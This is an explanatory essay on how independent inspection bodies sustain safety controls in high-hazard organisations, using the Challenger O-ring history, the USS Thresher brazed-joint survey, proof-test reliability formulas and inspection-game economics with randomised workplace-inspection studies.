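# How independent inspection bodies help sustain safety controls in high-hazard organisations

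## Why safety controls weaken and what an inspection body does

An inspection body in a hazardous industry checks whether an organisation's protections against serious accidents are in place and working, and does not report to the managers whose work it checks. Navies, nuclear operators, airlines and space agencies all deal with them. They exist because a high-hazard organisation, one whose mistakes can kill many people at once, depends on protections it rarely uses. Operators know within minutes when a pump that runs all day breaks down, but they may not find out that an emergency pump has seized up until there is an emergency.

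A *safety control* is a device, rule or procedure meant to prevent a serious accident or limit its harm, such as the fire door in a restaurant kitchen. A *hidden failure* is a fault in a safety control that shows only when someone tests the control or needs it. For example, the door may look sound but have a rusted latch that will not hold against a fire. *Drift* is the gradual departure of everyday practice from the standard, in steps that each seem harmless, as when a cook wedges the door open on one hot evening, then on every hot evening, then all year. The *line organisation* consists of the people who do the work and the managers responsible for its output, cost and schedule. In the restaurant, these are the cooks and the manager, who gain a little from the open door every night. The inspection body is like a fire officer from the town hall, who gains nothing from it.

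### How controls decay

Jens Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictured work as movement inside a space bounded by bankruptcy, unbearable workload and unsafe work. Managers push away from bankruptcy by asking for more output at less cost, and staff push away from overload by finding easier ways to do the job. Both pushes lead towards the safety boundary. People also vary how they work from day to day, which Rasmussen compared to the random jostling of gas molecules. They are therefore always trying out small shortcuts, and tend to favour those that save money or effort.

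Safety controls can weaken unnoticed because hazardous plants rely on defence in depth, meaning several separate protections against the same accident. If someone takes a shortcut and one protection lapses, the others still hold, so that person gets no warning. Whether the shortcut is safe also depends on what people in other departments have done to their own protections. For example, Rasmussen traced the 1987 capsizing of a ferry off Zeebrugge to decisions about ship design, berths, cargo, passenger numbers, scheduling and crew working patterns. Different people had made these decisions at different times, each trying to run their own part of the business efficiently.

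The best-known model of how weakened controls lead to accidents comes from the British psychologist James Reason. He distinguished active failures, which are slips and violations by the people operating the system, from latent failures, which designers, managers and maintenance crews introduce and which lie dormant until something triggers them. He compared each defence to a slice of Swiss cheese with holes that open, close and move. An accident happens when the holes in every slice line up.

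The protection offered by the slices in Reason's Swiss cheese model depends on whether their holes are independent. If three defences each fail one time in a hundred, for unrelated reasons, all three fail together one time in a million. Rasmussen argued that the reasons are related. He read the court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl as showing that the same commercial pressure weakened all the defences at once. Reason also traced latent failures to management decisions, and the two men disagree less than popular versions of the model suggest. Both relied on evidence from organisations that had accidents, which cannot show how many others kept their controls in order under the same pressure.

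Neither account explains how competent people look at a failing control and pass it as sound. In *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1997) proposed an explanation she called the normalisation of deviance. People first treat a piece of information as a sign of danger, then study it, and in an official decision reinterpret it as acceptable. That decision becomes the precedent for the next one. She developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

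### The Challenger O-rings

Each of the space shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint against the burning gas inside. According to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings. The starting standard therefore allowed no contact and no damage.

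In 1977 Thiokol pressurised a test case with water to about one and a half times firing pressure. The metal at the joint bent apart, although the designers had calculated that it would close up, and a wide enough gap could leave the backup ring touching nothing. Thiokol's engineers doubted that this mattered and scheduled no test to find out. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, called leaving the design alone "unacceptable". He later drafted two memoranda of protest, and investigators found no reply to them. In 1980 NASA classified the joint as having a working backup, although it noted in the same entry on its list of critical parts that nobody knew whether the backup would seal once pressure passed 40 per cent of the maximum.

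On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, 0.053 inches of a primary O-ring burnt away. By the original standard, the joint had failed. Managers did not raise the damage at the top-level review before the next flight, and Marshall gave it no tracking number.

By the end of 1982, further tests had persuaded Marshall that it could not count on the backup ring, and it reclassified the joint as a single point of failure. NASA's rules required the joint to survive one failure, so headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before a launch. Several of the managers involved later testified that they had still expected the backup to work except in the worst cases.

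O-ring erosion recurred in February 1984, in two joints of the same flight. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory ring with 0.095 inches removed still held pressure. The design was meant to prevent any erosion, but reviewers relied on this margin of about five per cent to approve the next flight, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion".

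In January 1985 a space shuttle launched with its booster joints at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch until then. Hot gas got past the primary sealing ring in two of the joints, and heat reached a backup ring for the first time. Thiokol told Marshall that cold made such leakage more likely and that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". The eighteen-page analysis reached headquarters as a single chart that did not mention temperature.

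Flights then continued even after erosion exceeded the calculated limit. After a flight in April 1985, engineers opened the joint between a booster and its nozzle and found that the primary ring had lost 0.171 inches, where the latest model allowed for 0.070, and had never sealed. The backup ring had held, but it was also burnt. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until the problem is resolved. He then waived it for six flights in a row. In December a Thiokol engineer asked for the problem to be closed while his colleagues were still looking for a remedy. When the Commission asked why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Staff who ran the tracking system marked the problem closed on 23 January, which Mulloy said was an error, and the constraint did not come up at the last review.

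Challenger flew five days later with its joints at 31°F, just below freezing. The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers had argued against launching below 53°F, but their management reversed the advice. The Commission found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about the engineers' advice or the recent history of the joint.

At each step the people in charge compared the new damage with the damage they had last accepted, and no longer with the 1977 design standard. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, called this "a kind of Russian roulette" because people took each safe return as evidence that the next flight would be a little safer than they had feared.

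The Commission and Vaughan agree on most of this sequence but differ over what kind of failure it was. The Commission blamed managers who minimised the problem and kept it from their superiors. Vaughan, who spent years in the archives, found that the same Thiokol engineers who protested on the last night had repeatedly recommended flight, and that a stretch of undamaged flights or a freak cold spell had made each warning look weaker than it does in hindsight. She concluded that NASA's managers had followed every launch rule and that the disaster came from conformity. That goes somewhat too far, because NASA's procedures also required project offices to tell programme management about launch constraints, and the Commission found that Marshall had not done so. But if Vaughan is even mostly right, an inspection body that looked for rule-breaking would have found little at Marshall. It would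 have needed to check the ring's performance against the original standard and ask why it had burnt at all.

### Four kinds of check

People use "inspection" loosely for several activities that find different things, and the shuttle programme supplies a case of each.

A *test of equipment* operates a control, or simulates the demand on it, to reveal hidden failures. How often to test can partly be calculated. One such test was the shuttle's leak check, in which technicians pumped air between the two rings in a joint after assembly. It could show that a ring was seated properly when tested, but not whether it would stay in contact with the metal as the joint opened in flight. The heat-resistant putty in the joint could mask a bad seal at low pressure, so NASA raised the test pressure to 200 pounds per square inch. This blew holes in the putty and gave hot gas a path to the rings. The joints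 between segments had one anomaly in the first nine flights, but after the change more than half the missions had one.

An *inspection of conduct* compares what people do with what the requirement tells them to do, and it is the check that catches drift. At Marshall, the project office had sent programme management no notices of its launch constraints, and an inspector might have discovered this by asking to see them.

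An *audit* examines whether the organisation carries out its own tests and inspections, keeps true records and acts on them. The tracking system at Marshall still listed the joint as having a backup five weeks after the accident and more than three years after the reclassification. An auditor could have found this error just by comparing two documents.

An *accident investigation* starts from known harm and works back to its causes. It has attention, staff and access that are hard to match, as the Commission did. But it comes too late to prevent that harm, and its investigators know which anomalies turned out to matter, something nobody could have known before the accident.

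### Three lines

Many organisations divide the work of control among three lines, a scheme that the Institute of Internal Auditors, the auditors' international association, promoted widely from 2013. The first line is the line organisation, which does the work, owns its risks and runs its own controls. The second is internal oversight by specialists in safety, quality or compliance, who set standards and monitor how the first line meets them. The third is independent audit, which checks the other two and reports to the top of the organisation. The scheme describes these duties but does not guarantee that anyone performs them.

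NASA formally had all three. Thiokol and Marshall's booster project were the doers. Internal oversight belonged to the safety, reliability and quality assurance offices, and the Commission noticed after many hours of testimony that no witness had mentioned them. Marshall's director of quality reported to the director who oversaw development of the hardware. The Chief Engineer at headquarters, who answered for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20, of whom one spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality and another spent a tenth. Internal oversight also weakened over time. Marshall's safety staff shrank as the flight rate rose, on the theory that routine operations needed less checking. In 1983 the safety director at the Johnson Space Center, who wanted to streamline the system, proposed the change that stopped Marshall's reports of safety problems and trends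 from reaching programme management.

NASA's closest equivalent to an independent auditor was the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress had created after the Apollo fire of 1967. It had at most nine members, up to four of them from NASA, and its remit ranged from landing gear to management. The Commission found no sign that the panel had ever looked at the design of the booster joint. Vaughan's *System Effects* explains that the internal safety offices were close to the work but depended on the organisation they checked for money and authority, while the outside panel was independent but visited too seldom. Both learned only about what the project engineers had already decided was a problem. Vaughan called this "structural secrecy" because it doesn't require anyone to hide anything. Seventeen years after the Challenger accident, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia to a strike by insulating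 foam, which had also hit shuttles on earlier flights. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) again described safety staff who had stayed silent.

Rasmussen argued that a separate safety organisation becomes obsolete where the law sets safety goals and leaves the methods to the company, because safety then becomes one of the aims of ordinary management. Managers who know the hazard well may control it better than a distant office that issues rules. But he also wrote that no control system performs better than its measuring channel, and he observed that governments that loosened their rules had to add monitoring to compensate. At Marshall, safety information passed through people who had a schedule to keep, and merging the safety staff further into the project would not have changed that.

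### What a clean record shows

Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, and people at NASA took confidence from that record, though it justified very little. If every flight had carried a one-in-25 chance of disaster, there would still have been about a 38 per cent chance of 24 safe returns in a row. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, 24 successes rule out only a loss rate worse than about one in nine. Ruling out one in a thousand takes roughly 3,000 flights without a loss. The record was even weaker evidence than these figures suggest, because they apply only if the danger stays the same from flight to flight, and Challenger launched in colder weather than any shuttle before it.

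Rasmussen distinguished hazards by how often they cause accidents and how severe those accidents are. Where accidents are small and frequent, as on building sites, an organisation can count injuries to see whether it is improving. Where they are rare and catastrophic, as with a reactor meltdown, it cannot rely on counting them. It has to identify in advance the defences that prevent such an accident, then check each one separately while the plant runs. Faults in single defences are common enough to measure, even when accidents that require all of them to fail are too rare.

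The shuttle's records support his point. The shuttle had flown 24 times without an accident, but its damage records showed that damage was more common in the cold. Heat had damaged the rings on three of the 20 flights with joints at 66°F or warmer, and on all four flights at 63°F or colder. Nobody at NASA or Thiokol put the figures together in that way. On the night before the launch, managers compared only the flights with damage, and so saw no pattern. Marshall's director of quality said afterwards that, properly assembled, "the data just jumps off the page at you."

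The rarity of disasters also makes inspection bodies hard to evaluate. An operator that goes twenty years under inspection without a disaster might have avoided one anyway, and a single disaster does not prove its inspectors useless. Even for the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which followed the sinking of USS Thresher in 1963, there are only a handful of losses to compare. Most evidence about whether inspection works therefore has to come from more common events: the faults that checks find, how long those faults had existed, and what people do differently when they expect to be checked.

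## Finding hidden failures: how often to inspect and how much to check

How long a hidden failure lasts depends mostly on how soon somebody tests the control. A fire officer who tests a kitchen fire door once a year may find a latch that rusted solid last week or eleven months ago. Reliability engineers decide how often to test a control by calculating the average chance that it won't work when someone needs it.

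### The average chance that a control is dead

The calculation needs the rate of hidden failures, λ (lambda), and the test interval, T, which is the time between checks of the same control. If λ is 0.1 a year, a control of this kind fails unnoticed about once in ten years of service.

Suppose the officer has just found the latch sound, and that a working latch is as likely to fail in one week as in any other. The chance that it still works t years later is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718, so the chance that it has failed is 1 − e^(−λt). The chance of failure starts at zero after a test and climbs until the officer tries the latch again and has any fault repaired, which returns it to zero. Plotted over many years, it looks like the teeth of a saw.

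A fire can start on any day, so what matters is the average height of the teeth. Adding up the chance of failure over one interval and dividing by T gives:

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−λt)) dt = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

When λT is small, each tooth is almost a straight line from zero to λT, so its average height is λT/2. In other words, a latch that fails between two tests does so, on average, about halfway through the interval, and the failure goes unnoticed until the next test. The derivation follows Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. "PFD" stands for probability of failure on demand.

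A latch with a failure rate of λ = 0.1 a year that is tested yearly will be out of action for an average of 4.8 per cent of the time, or about 18 days a year. Testing every three years raises this to 13.6 per cent. The approximation λT/2 gives 5 and 15 per cent, which is close enough for most purposes.

Most tests of a good control find nothing. In one of Lundteigen and Rausand's examples, technicians test a component once a year and can expect to wait about 56 years before a test finds a failure. With 25 such components on a site, they would find a failure about every second year. A manager who looks at one component's test history will see only passes and may well conclude that the tests waste money. An organisation also needs results from many similar components before it can estimate the failure rate λ.

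IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems such as automatic shutdowns, gives the formula official standing. The worked example in *Partial Proof Testing Example*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, takes λT/2 from the British edition of the standard. It limits the formula to controls that face a real demand no more than once a year, and no more than twice as often as their scheduled tests. If a control faces emergencies more often than that, its faults will come to light when it fails in one.

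IEC 61508 also sorts safety systems into four levels by their average chance of failure. The lowest level covers chances between 1 and 10 per cent, so the latch would qualify with yearly tests but not with tests every three years. Engineers can also start from the level they need and calculate the test interval that achieves it. Keeping the latch below 1 per cent, for example, would require a test about every ten weeks. *How to decide the proof test frequency?*, a guide from the consultancy Risknowlogy, quotes IEC 61511, the related standard for the process industries, which requires operators to set their test schedules by this calculation.

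### Coverage

The calculation so far holds only if a test reveals every fault. The fire officer can pull on the latch, but he can't set fire to the door to see whether its core still resists heat. A check's *coverage* is the share of possible faults it would reveal. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call the assumption of full coverage "overly optimistic" for many industrial systems. A complete test might require operators to cause the upset that the control exists to stop, which can be impossible or dangerous.

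Faults that the regular test misses stay hidden until someone takes the control apart. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime*, a paper from a maker of industrial control equipment, splits the failure rate accordingly. If C is the coverage and L is the time between complete overhauls, the average chance of a dead control is roughly:

C × λT/2 + (1 − C) × λL/2

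Suppose the officer's yearly test reveals 80 per cent of the faults in the door, and a joiner finds the rest at an overhaul every ten years. The faults the test reveals contribute 0.8 × 0.1 × 1/2, or 4 per cent. The rest contribute 0.2 × 0.1 × 10/2, or 10 per cent, so a fifth of the faults accounts for most of the danger. The total is 14 per cent (13 without the approximation), about the same as testing everything every three years.

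If the officer came twice as often, the figure would fall only to 12 per cent. Even trying the latch every hour would not bring it below about 10 per cent. But a yearly test that revealed 90 per cent of the faults would lower it to 9.5 per cent. Coverage can therefore matter more than frequency, although organisations usually find it easier to count their tests than to work out what those tests would miss.

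To surface in an emergency, the crew of USS Thresher, an American nuclear submarine, would blow compressed air into the ballast tanks and force the seawater out. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *What Did the Thresher Disaster Court of Inquiry Find?*, the Navy had tested such systems only for a few seconds at a time, at shallow depth. Thresher sank on 10 April 1963 with 129 people aboard. The court of inquiry then ordered a longer blow on her sister ship, Tinosa. The U.S. Navy's *Record of Proceedings of a Court of Inquiry* (1963) describes how moisture in the expanding air froze on the strainers in the air line and blocked them in about thirty seconds. A crew could have run the short test every day for years without finding this fault, because the test ended before ice could block the strainers.

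### Sampling

Organisations with thousands of similar items often check only some of them. If a share p of the items is faulty, one check on an item picked at random finds nothing wrong with probability 1 − p. The probability that n such checks all find nothing is (1 − p)^n.

If 2 per cent of items are faulty, an inspector who checks 50 will find no faults 36 per cent of the time, and one who checks 150 will find none 5 per cent of the time. As a rule of thumb, a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one fault requires about 3/p checks, where p is the proportion of items that are faulty. The size of the population hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 150 checks are about as informative for 30,000 items as for 3,000.

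Real inspection samples are often smaller than this. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, sets out its sample sizes in *Testing and Maintenance of Equipment Important to Risk* (2026), in force since July. At most sites its inspectors must review at least 30 to 35 equipment tests a year, and the NRC budgets around 200 hours for this. If one test in ten were defective, a random sample of 30 would miss all the defective tests only 4 per cent of the time. If one in fifty were defective, it would miss them all more than half the time. The inspectors can improve these odds by choosing the tests that matter most to safety, but then the results no longer give a fair estimate for the plant as a whole.

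Sampling detects widespread faults much better than isolated ones. If a submarine had a single bad pipe joint among 3,000, a sample of 150 would miss it 95 per cent of the time, and inspectors would have to check every joint to be sure of finding it. So a sample can show that a manufacturing process produces bad joints, but repairing only the ones found in the sample does little for safety.

### The joints of USS Thresher

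The submarine Thresher had over 3,000 silver-brazed joints at least two inches across in systems where a leak would be dangerous. A worker makes such a joint by melting a silver alloy into the narrow gap between a pipe and its fitting. The Portsmouth Naval Shipyard, which built the boat between 1958 and 1961, checked the joints by looking at them, tapping them with a mallet and filling the pipes with water at high pressure. None of these tests shows how much of the gap the alloy has filled, and a poorly filled joint can hold for a while and give way later. In November 1960 a five-inch joint on another submarine, USS Barbel, failed during a dive at about 650 feet. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Was the Thresher Ready for Sea?* (2023) counts six recent failures of submarine joints that had passed their pressure tests.

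By 1962 the yard had a better test, which used ultrasound to measure the bonded area. The Bureau of Ships, the Navy's engineering headquarters, set 40 per cent bond as the standard. In August 1962, when Thresher was in the yard for what became a nine-month overhaul, the Bureau said that inspecting such joints was urgent. It ordered Portsmouth to keep at least one ultrasonic team working throughout the overhaul and to test as many joints as possible.

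Portsmouth's work on another submarine, USS Skipjack, had already given it reason to expect poor results. Captain John Guerry of the shipyard told the U.S. Navy's court that his people had examined 1,120 of her joints by eye and under water pressure, and had rejected 97. When they tested 59 of those 97 ultrasonically, about half passed. Of 109 other joints picked at random, 18 failed the ultrasonic test. The old and new tests were clearly finding different faults, and relying on the old ones alone would have let many weak joints through.

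About a quarter of the Skipjack joints that the yard tested with ultrasound were below standard, or 19 per cent excluding the 59 that inspectors had already rejected by other means. The court's president asked Guerry whether the result had worried the yard's management about the coming work on Thresher, and he said he did not believe it had.

On Thresher, the team started with the joints that were easy to reach, because thick insulation covered the rest and the team had orders not to delay the boat. By 29 November it had tested 145 old joints and rejected 20 (13.8 per cent). The quality assurance division then asked whether to strip the insulation and continue. On 4 December the yard decided not to, and testing stopped. Other work kept the boat in overhaul for another four months.

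*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), given to a congressional committee, applied the result to the whole boat. If 14 per cent of about 3,000 joints were substandard, Thresher had more than 400 bad joints. With a sample of 145, random error alone means the true number could be between about 270 and 610. The team also chose joints that were easy to reach, so the sample was not random, and nobody can say whether the joints under the insulation were better or worse. But no plausible correction would bring the number close to zero. Even if the yard had repaired all 20 bad joints it found, nearly 400 would probably have remained.

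The survey checked more than enough joints to show the yard that it had a general problem. If 13.8 per cent of joints are bad, 20 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The yard had checked seven times that many and found 20 bad joints. The survey failed because nobody used the result. The U.S. Navy's court called the rejection rate "a clear indicator that additional action was required" and found that the yard had reported neither the rate nor its decision to the Bureau of Ships. Thresher's captain received a copy of the decision, but no one above him in the operational chain of command did.

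The people at Portsmouth had reasons for what they did. The ultrasonic test was new, and in *USS Thresher* (Houston, 2020) a rear admiral recalls that the Navy did not understand it well and did not require repairs to a joint that failed it but passed the visual and pressure tests. Guerry said that having to identify and record each joint on Thresher had slowed his team, which had kept no such records on Skipjack. The yard also had great confidence in its brazing. But the Bureau had ordered the new test because joints that passed the old ones were failing at sea, so letting the old tests overrule it meant relying on the checks that were less likely to find a bad joint.

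Thresher left for sea trials on 9 April 1963 and was lost the next morning. The court thought that a pipe between two and five inches across had probably failed in the engine room, that the water had shorted electrical equipment and shut down the reactor, and that ice had then blocked the ballast system. It listed a faulty brazed joint first among six possible sources of the flooding, but warned that conjecture might come to be treated as fact. The U.S. Naval Institute's article disputes that there was a major flood, partly because an acoustics expert who briefed the court found none of the sounds he would have expected from one. On the article's account, the joints may still have let in enough water to make the boat too heavy. The case is therefore better evidence that an organisation can measure a serious weakness and sail anyway than that the weakness sank the boat. The Navy designed its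 submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, to stop boats from sailing with such weaknesses.

### When testing does harm

Testing a control can take it out of service, wear it out, or leave it in worse condition. The formula does not include these effects, so it always favours more frequent testing.

Suppose each test puts the control out of action for a time d. This adds d/T to the average chance that the control is not working, making the total λT/2 + d/T. A longer interval increases the first term and reduces the second, and the total is lowest when T = √(2d/λ). For a latch with λ = 0.1 failures a year that is out of use for one day at each test, the best interval is about twelve weeks. Testing more often would make the latch less reliable, even if the tests cost nothing.

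Technicians may also forget to restore a control after testing it, for example by leaving a valve shut after a pump test. If this happens after 2 per cent of tests and nobody notices until the next one, it adds about two percentage points to the share of time the control is out of action, however short the interval between tests. In its 2021 instructions, the NRC told inspectors to look for equipment that staff had not realigned after testing.

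A shock test also damaged Thresher. In 1962 the Navy exploded 10,000-pound charges near her, some within 370 feet, to find out how well she withstood shock. Inspectors checked the boat carefully afterwards, but they were still finding damage well into the overhaul, including loose foundation bolts in January 1963 and a misaligned pump in March. The U.S. Navy's court put undiscovered shock damage second on its list of possible causes of the flooding.

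American nuclear regulation has moved towards fewer tests, partly because testing has side effects. The NRC's *Westinghouse RPS Surveillance Frequencies and Out-of-Service Times* considers a proposal to test parts of the reactor shutdown system every three months instead of every month. By the formula λT/2, this triples the average chance that those parts have an undetected fault. The NRC expected the change to slightly raise the risk of a core melt from a reactor failing to shut down, and to lower the risk of one from needless shutdowns triggered by tests. A later study for the NRC worked out how to measure the harm from such shutdowns and from the wear that testing causes.

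Since 2009 the NRC has gone further by letting operators move most time-based test frequencies out of a plant's operating licence and into a programme that the plant controls (Federal Register, 2009). The tests themselves remain in the licence. Operators can change a frequency without asking the NRC to approve each change, but they must follow the method in *Risk-Informed Method for Control of Surveillance Frequencies* (2007), published by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association. NEI's *NRC Grants Plants Flexibility in Maintenance Checks* (2018) reported that more than 80 per cent of the operating fleet had adopted the programme.

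Operators save money and shutdown time when they lengthen an interval, but the evidence is mixed on whether they lengthen every interval they can. The Byron plant in Illinois had made 14 changes, according to NEI. The Callaway plant in Missouri gained permission to change intervals in July 2011 but had made only two extensions by the end of 2017, according to Li and Billings in *Surveillance Frequency Control Program Implementing Insights*. The NRC suggests that its inspectors include tests with changed frequencies in their yearly samples. The inspectors can then compare the operator's assumptions about λ with later test results.

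Oak Ridge National Laboratory and other American laboratories are studying longer intervals between manual tests for digital equipment that monitors itself. Self-monitoring cuts the time between checks (T) almost to nothing for the faults it catches, so manual tests add little for those faults. The case for a longer interval therefore depends on knowing how many faults self-monitoring misses.

### Failures that come together

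Engineers often install two or three copies of a control so that one can fail safely. If the kitchen had two doors in a row, each with λ = 0.1 a year and a yearly test, the average chance of finding both latches failed would be (λT)²/3, or about 0.33 per cent. Multiplying the two latches' separate averages gives only 0.23 per cent, because it ignores the fact that both are most likely to have failed in the same weeks, just before the officer's visit. Testing them six months apart, each still once a year, would lower the chance to about 0.21 per cent.

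This calculation assumes that the two latches fail for unrelated reasons. Engineers usually allow for shared causes by assuming that some fraction β (beta) of failures disables every copy at once. Even a small β changes the result a lot. If one latch failure in ten comes from a leaking pipe that rusts both, the chance that both are dead rises from 0.33 per cent to about 0.77 per cent. In Lundteigen and Rausand's example of a system that needs two of its three components to work, a tenth of failures are shared, and these account for about 87 per cent of the average chance that the system is dead.

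Testing redundant parts one at a time will not reveal that a single event can disable them all. On Thresher, the two oil pumps for each main electrical generator were close together in the same low pocket of the hull, where one jet of seawater could reach both. Each pump could have passed every test. To find this fault, an inspector had to look at where the pumps were and consider what a leak there would do.

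However, a common cause can help an inspector who checks only a sample. Portsmouth made Thresher's joints in the same few years with the same methods, so 20 bad joints were evidence about thousands of others. If each bad joint had come from an unrelated accident, the yard would have had better grounds for repairing only those 20.

### Faults that people put back

The calculations also assume that a repaired control keeps working until chance breaks it again. This is reasonable for a latch, though an old latch may fail more often than a new one. It is much less reasonable for something that people do. A cook who has wedged the fire door open all year can remove the wedge on the morning of the officer's visit and put it back a week later. The officer records a working control, and λT/2 gives an expected dead time of a few weeks a year, but the door is open for 51 weeks out of 52. Monthly visits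 would still leave it open about three weeks in four, unless the cook changed what he did between them.

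## How the prospect of inspection changes conduct between visits

A cook who wedges a fire door open gains a little convenience every day and risks being caught only when the fire officer visits. Economists model such choices as an *inspection game*, in which an operator decides whether to maintain a safety control and an inspector decides whether to visit.

### When neglect stops paying

Suppose the cook saves an amount g each month by leaving the door open, and loses L if the officer catches him. The officer comes in any given month with probability q, and a visit reveals the neglect with probability d. The cook does better to keep the door shut when:

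q × d × L > g

If g is 10, L is 200 and d is 0.5, a neglectful cook loses 100 on average from each visit, so he will shut the door only if the chance of a visit is above 10 per cent a month. With one visit a year, in a month he cannot predict, the chance is 8.3 per cent and he leaves the door open, but with two it is 16.7 per cent and he shuts it. Halving the interval between tests roughly halved the time the rusty latch was out of action, whereas a second yearly visit ends the neglect with the wedge altogether, so a third adds nothing.

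The officer could also get the door shut by detecting more violations or punishing them more harshly. Harsher punishment looks cheapest, because a town spends little on fines it rarely has to impose. The economist Gary Becker suggested in 1968 that the best policy combined the highest possible penalties with the lowest possible chance of catching anyone, as Franckx (2002) recounts in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*.

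Regulators with few inspectors depend on the prospect of a visit to influence firms. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is responsible for about 8 million workplaces. Even with help from state agencies, it can visit fewer than 1 per cent of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). If a firm has a 1 per cent chance of a visit each year, and a visit has a 50 per cent chance of detecting neglect, the penalty must exceed 200 times the yearly saving from neglect to make it unprofitable on average.

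### When the inspector chooses too

So far the chance of a visit from the officer, like the chance of rain, has not depended on what the cook does. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, called this assumption the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone on his island until he found a footprint. Inspectors, however, notice how operators behave and adjust their visits.

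Suppose a visit costs the officer 4, and catching a neglected door is worth 40 to him, whether for the danger he removes or the credit he earns. Since he detects half of the neglect, a visit repays its cost only if more than 20 per cent of cooks neglect their doors (0.5 × 40 × 0.2 = 4). If more of them do, he visits constantly and the cooks shut their doors. He then finds nothing and stops visiting, the cooks open their doors again, and he comes back. Neither side can gain by changing only when cooks neglect 20 per cent of doors and the officer visits in 10 per cent of months. If c is the cost of a visit and V the value of a catch, the two rates are:

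rate of neglect = c / (d × V)

rate of visits = g / (d × L)

The penalty L affects only the rate of visits. If the town doubles it to 400, the officer visits in 5 per cent of months instead of 10, and a fifth of the doors stay open as before. Cooks behave better at first, but the officer then finds less and comes less often, and the cooks slip back. Tsebelis showed that the same holds for rewards, so a subsidy for fire doors would also reduce visits, not neglect. Cheaper visits and more credit for each catch do reduce neglect in this model. Better detection also helps. If d rises to 0.8, neglect falls to 12.5 per cent, even though the officer comes less often.

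Franckx reports that the economists Jack Hirshleifer and Eric Rasmusen disputed this result in 1992, arguing that police can announce a policy and stick to it. If the officer commits to visiting in 11 per cent of months, whatever he finds, every cook shuts his door. Penalties then matter again, because if L were 400, committing to 6 per cent of months would be enough.

They also argued that people choose how much to comply, as a plant does when it decides how much to spend on maintenance, and that in that case penalties affect conduct even without a commitment. In Franckx's own model, where operators choose among several levels of spending, a small change in fines does not change the rate of violation, but a large one can change which levels operators choose. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016), a working paper on tax evasion, goes further and calls Tsebelis's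 result misleading.

The objection about commitment matters most for an inspection body, because commitments are hard to keep. Once every door is shut, each visit costs 4 and finds nothing, so whoever pays for the visits sees cutting them as an easy saving. NASA reasoned in much the same way when it let the safety staff at Marshall shrink as the flight rate rose. A rule that fixes a minimum number of checks, like the NRC's for equipment tests at reactors, makes it harder for inspectors to relax when they stop finding faults, as does choosing which sites to visit by lottery.

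Inspectors who cannot make enough visits to deter neglect everywhere can concentrate them. If the officer can visit in only 5 per cent of months, spreading the visits evenly changes nothing, because every cook still gains from neglect. If he announces that he will be active in half the months, and visits in just over 10 per cent of those, the doors stay shut in those months. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) showed in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* that random bursts of intense policing can be part of the best strategy for police with various aims. Traffic data from the Belgian police supported the theory's implications.

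### What happens at inspected workplaces

Few cooks or plant managers know the chance of a visit, and fewer still calculate from it whether to comply. Inspections may also work in ways that have little to do with deterrence. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2017) pointed out in *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* that firms correct the violations inspectors find, that visits make people think about safety, and that inspectors pass on good practice. An inspection may also make managers think another is more likely, which is the only one of these effects that the inspection game describes.

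Researchers cannot measure the total effect of inspections just by comparing inspected workplaces with others, because inspectors go where people are already getting hurt. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* explains that this makes inspections look worse for safety than they are.

California's safety agency must choose some of its inspections at random, which helps researchers to isolate the effect of inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4 per cent relative to the others (95 per cent confidence interval 2.1 to 17.7 per cent), and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. The researchers found no sign that the inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or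 were more likely to close.

The researchers did not know which firms had been in the lottery, so they chose their own comparison group of uninspected firms in the same industry and region with at least ten employees. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip firms that the lottery had chosen. The comparison was therefore not a true experiment, and the U.S. Department of Labor's review of the study, also titled *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, rated its causal evidence as "moderate". However, injury rates in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections. The researchers also counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, so the fall in injuries does not depend on how firms filled in the logs that inspectors read.

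A federal programme came closer to a real trial. OSHA listed the workplaces with the highest injury rates in hazardous industries, and a computer program randomly chose as many as each local office said it could inspect. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which funded the research, covers 13,251 workplaces in the draws from 2001 to 2010. Over the year of the draw and the next three, the workplaces chosen had 3 per cent fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work than those not chosen.

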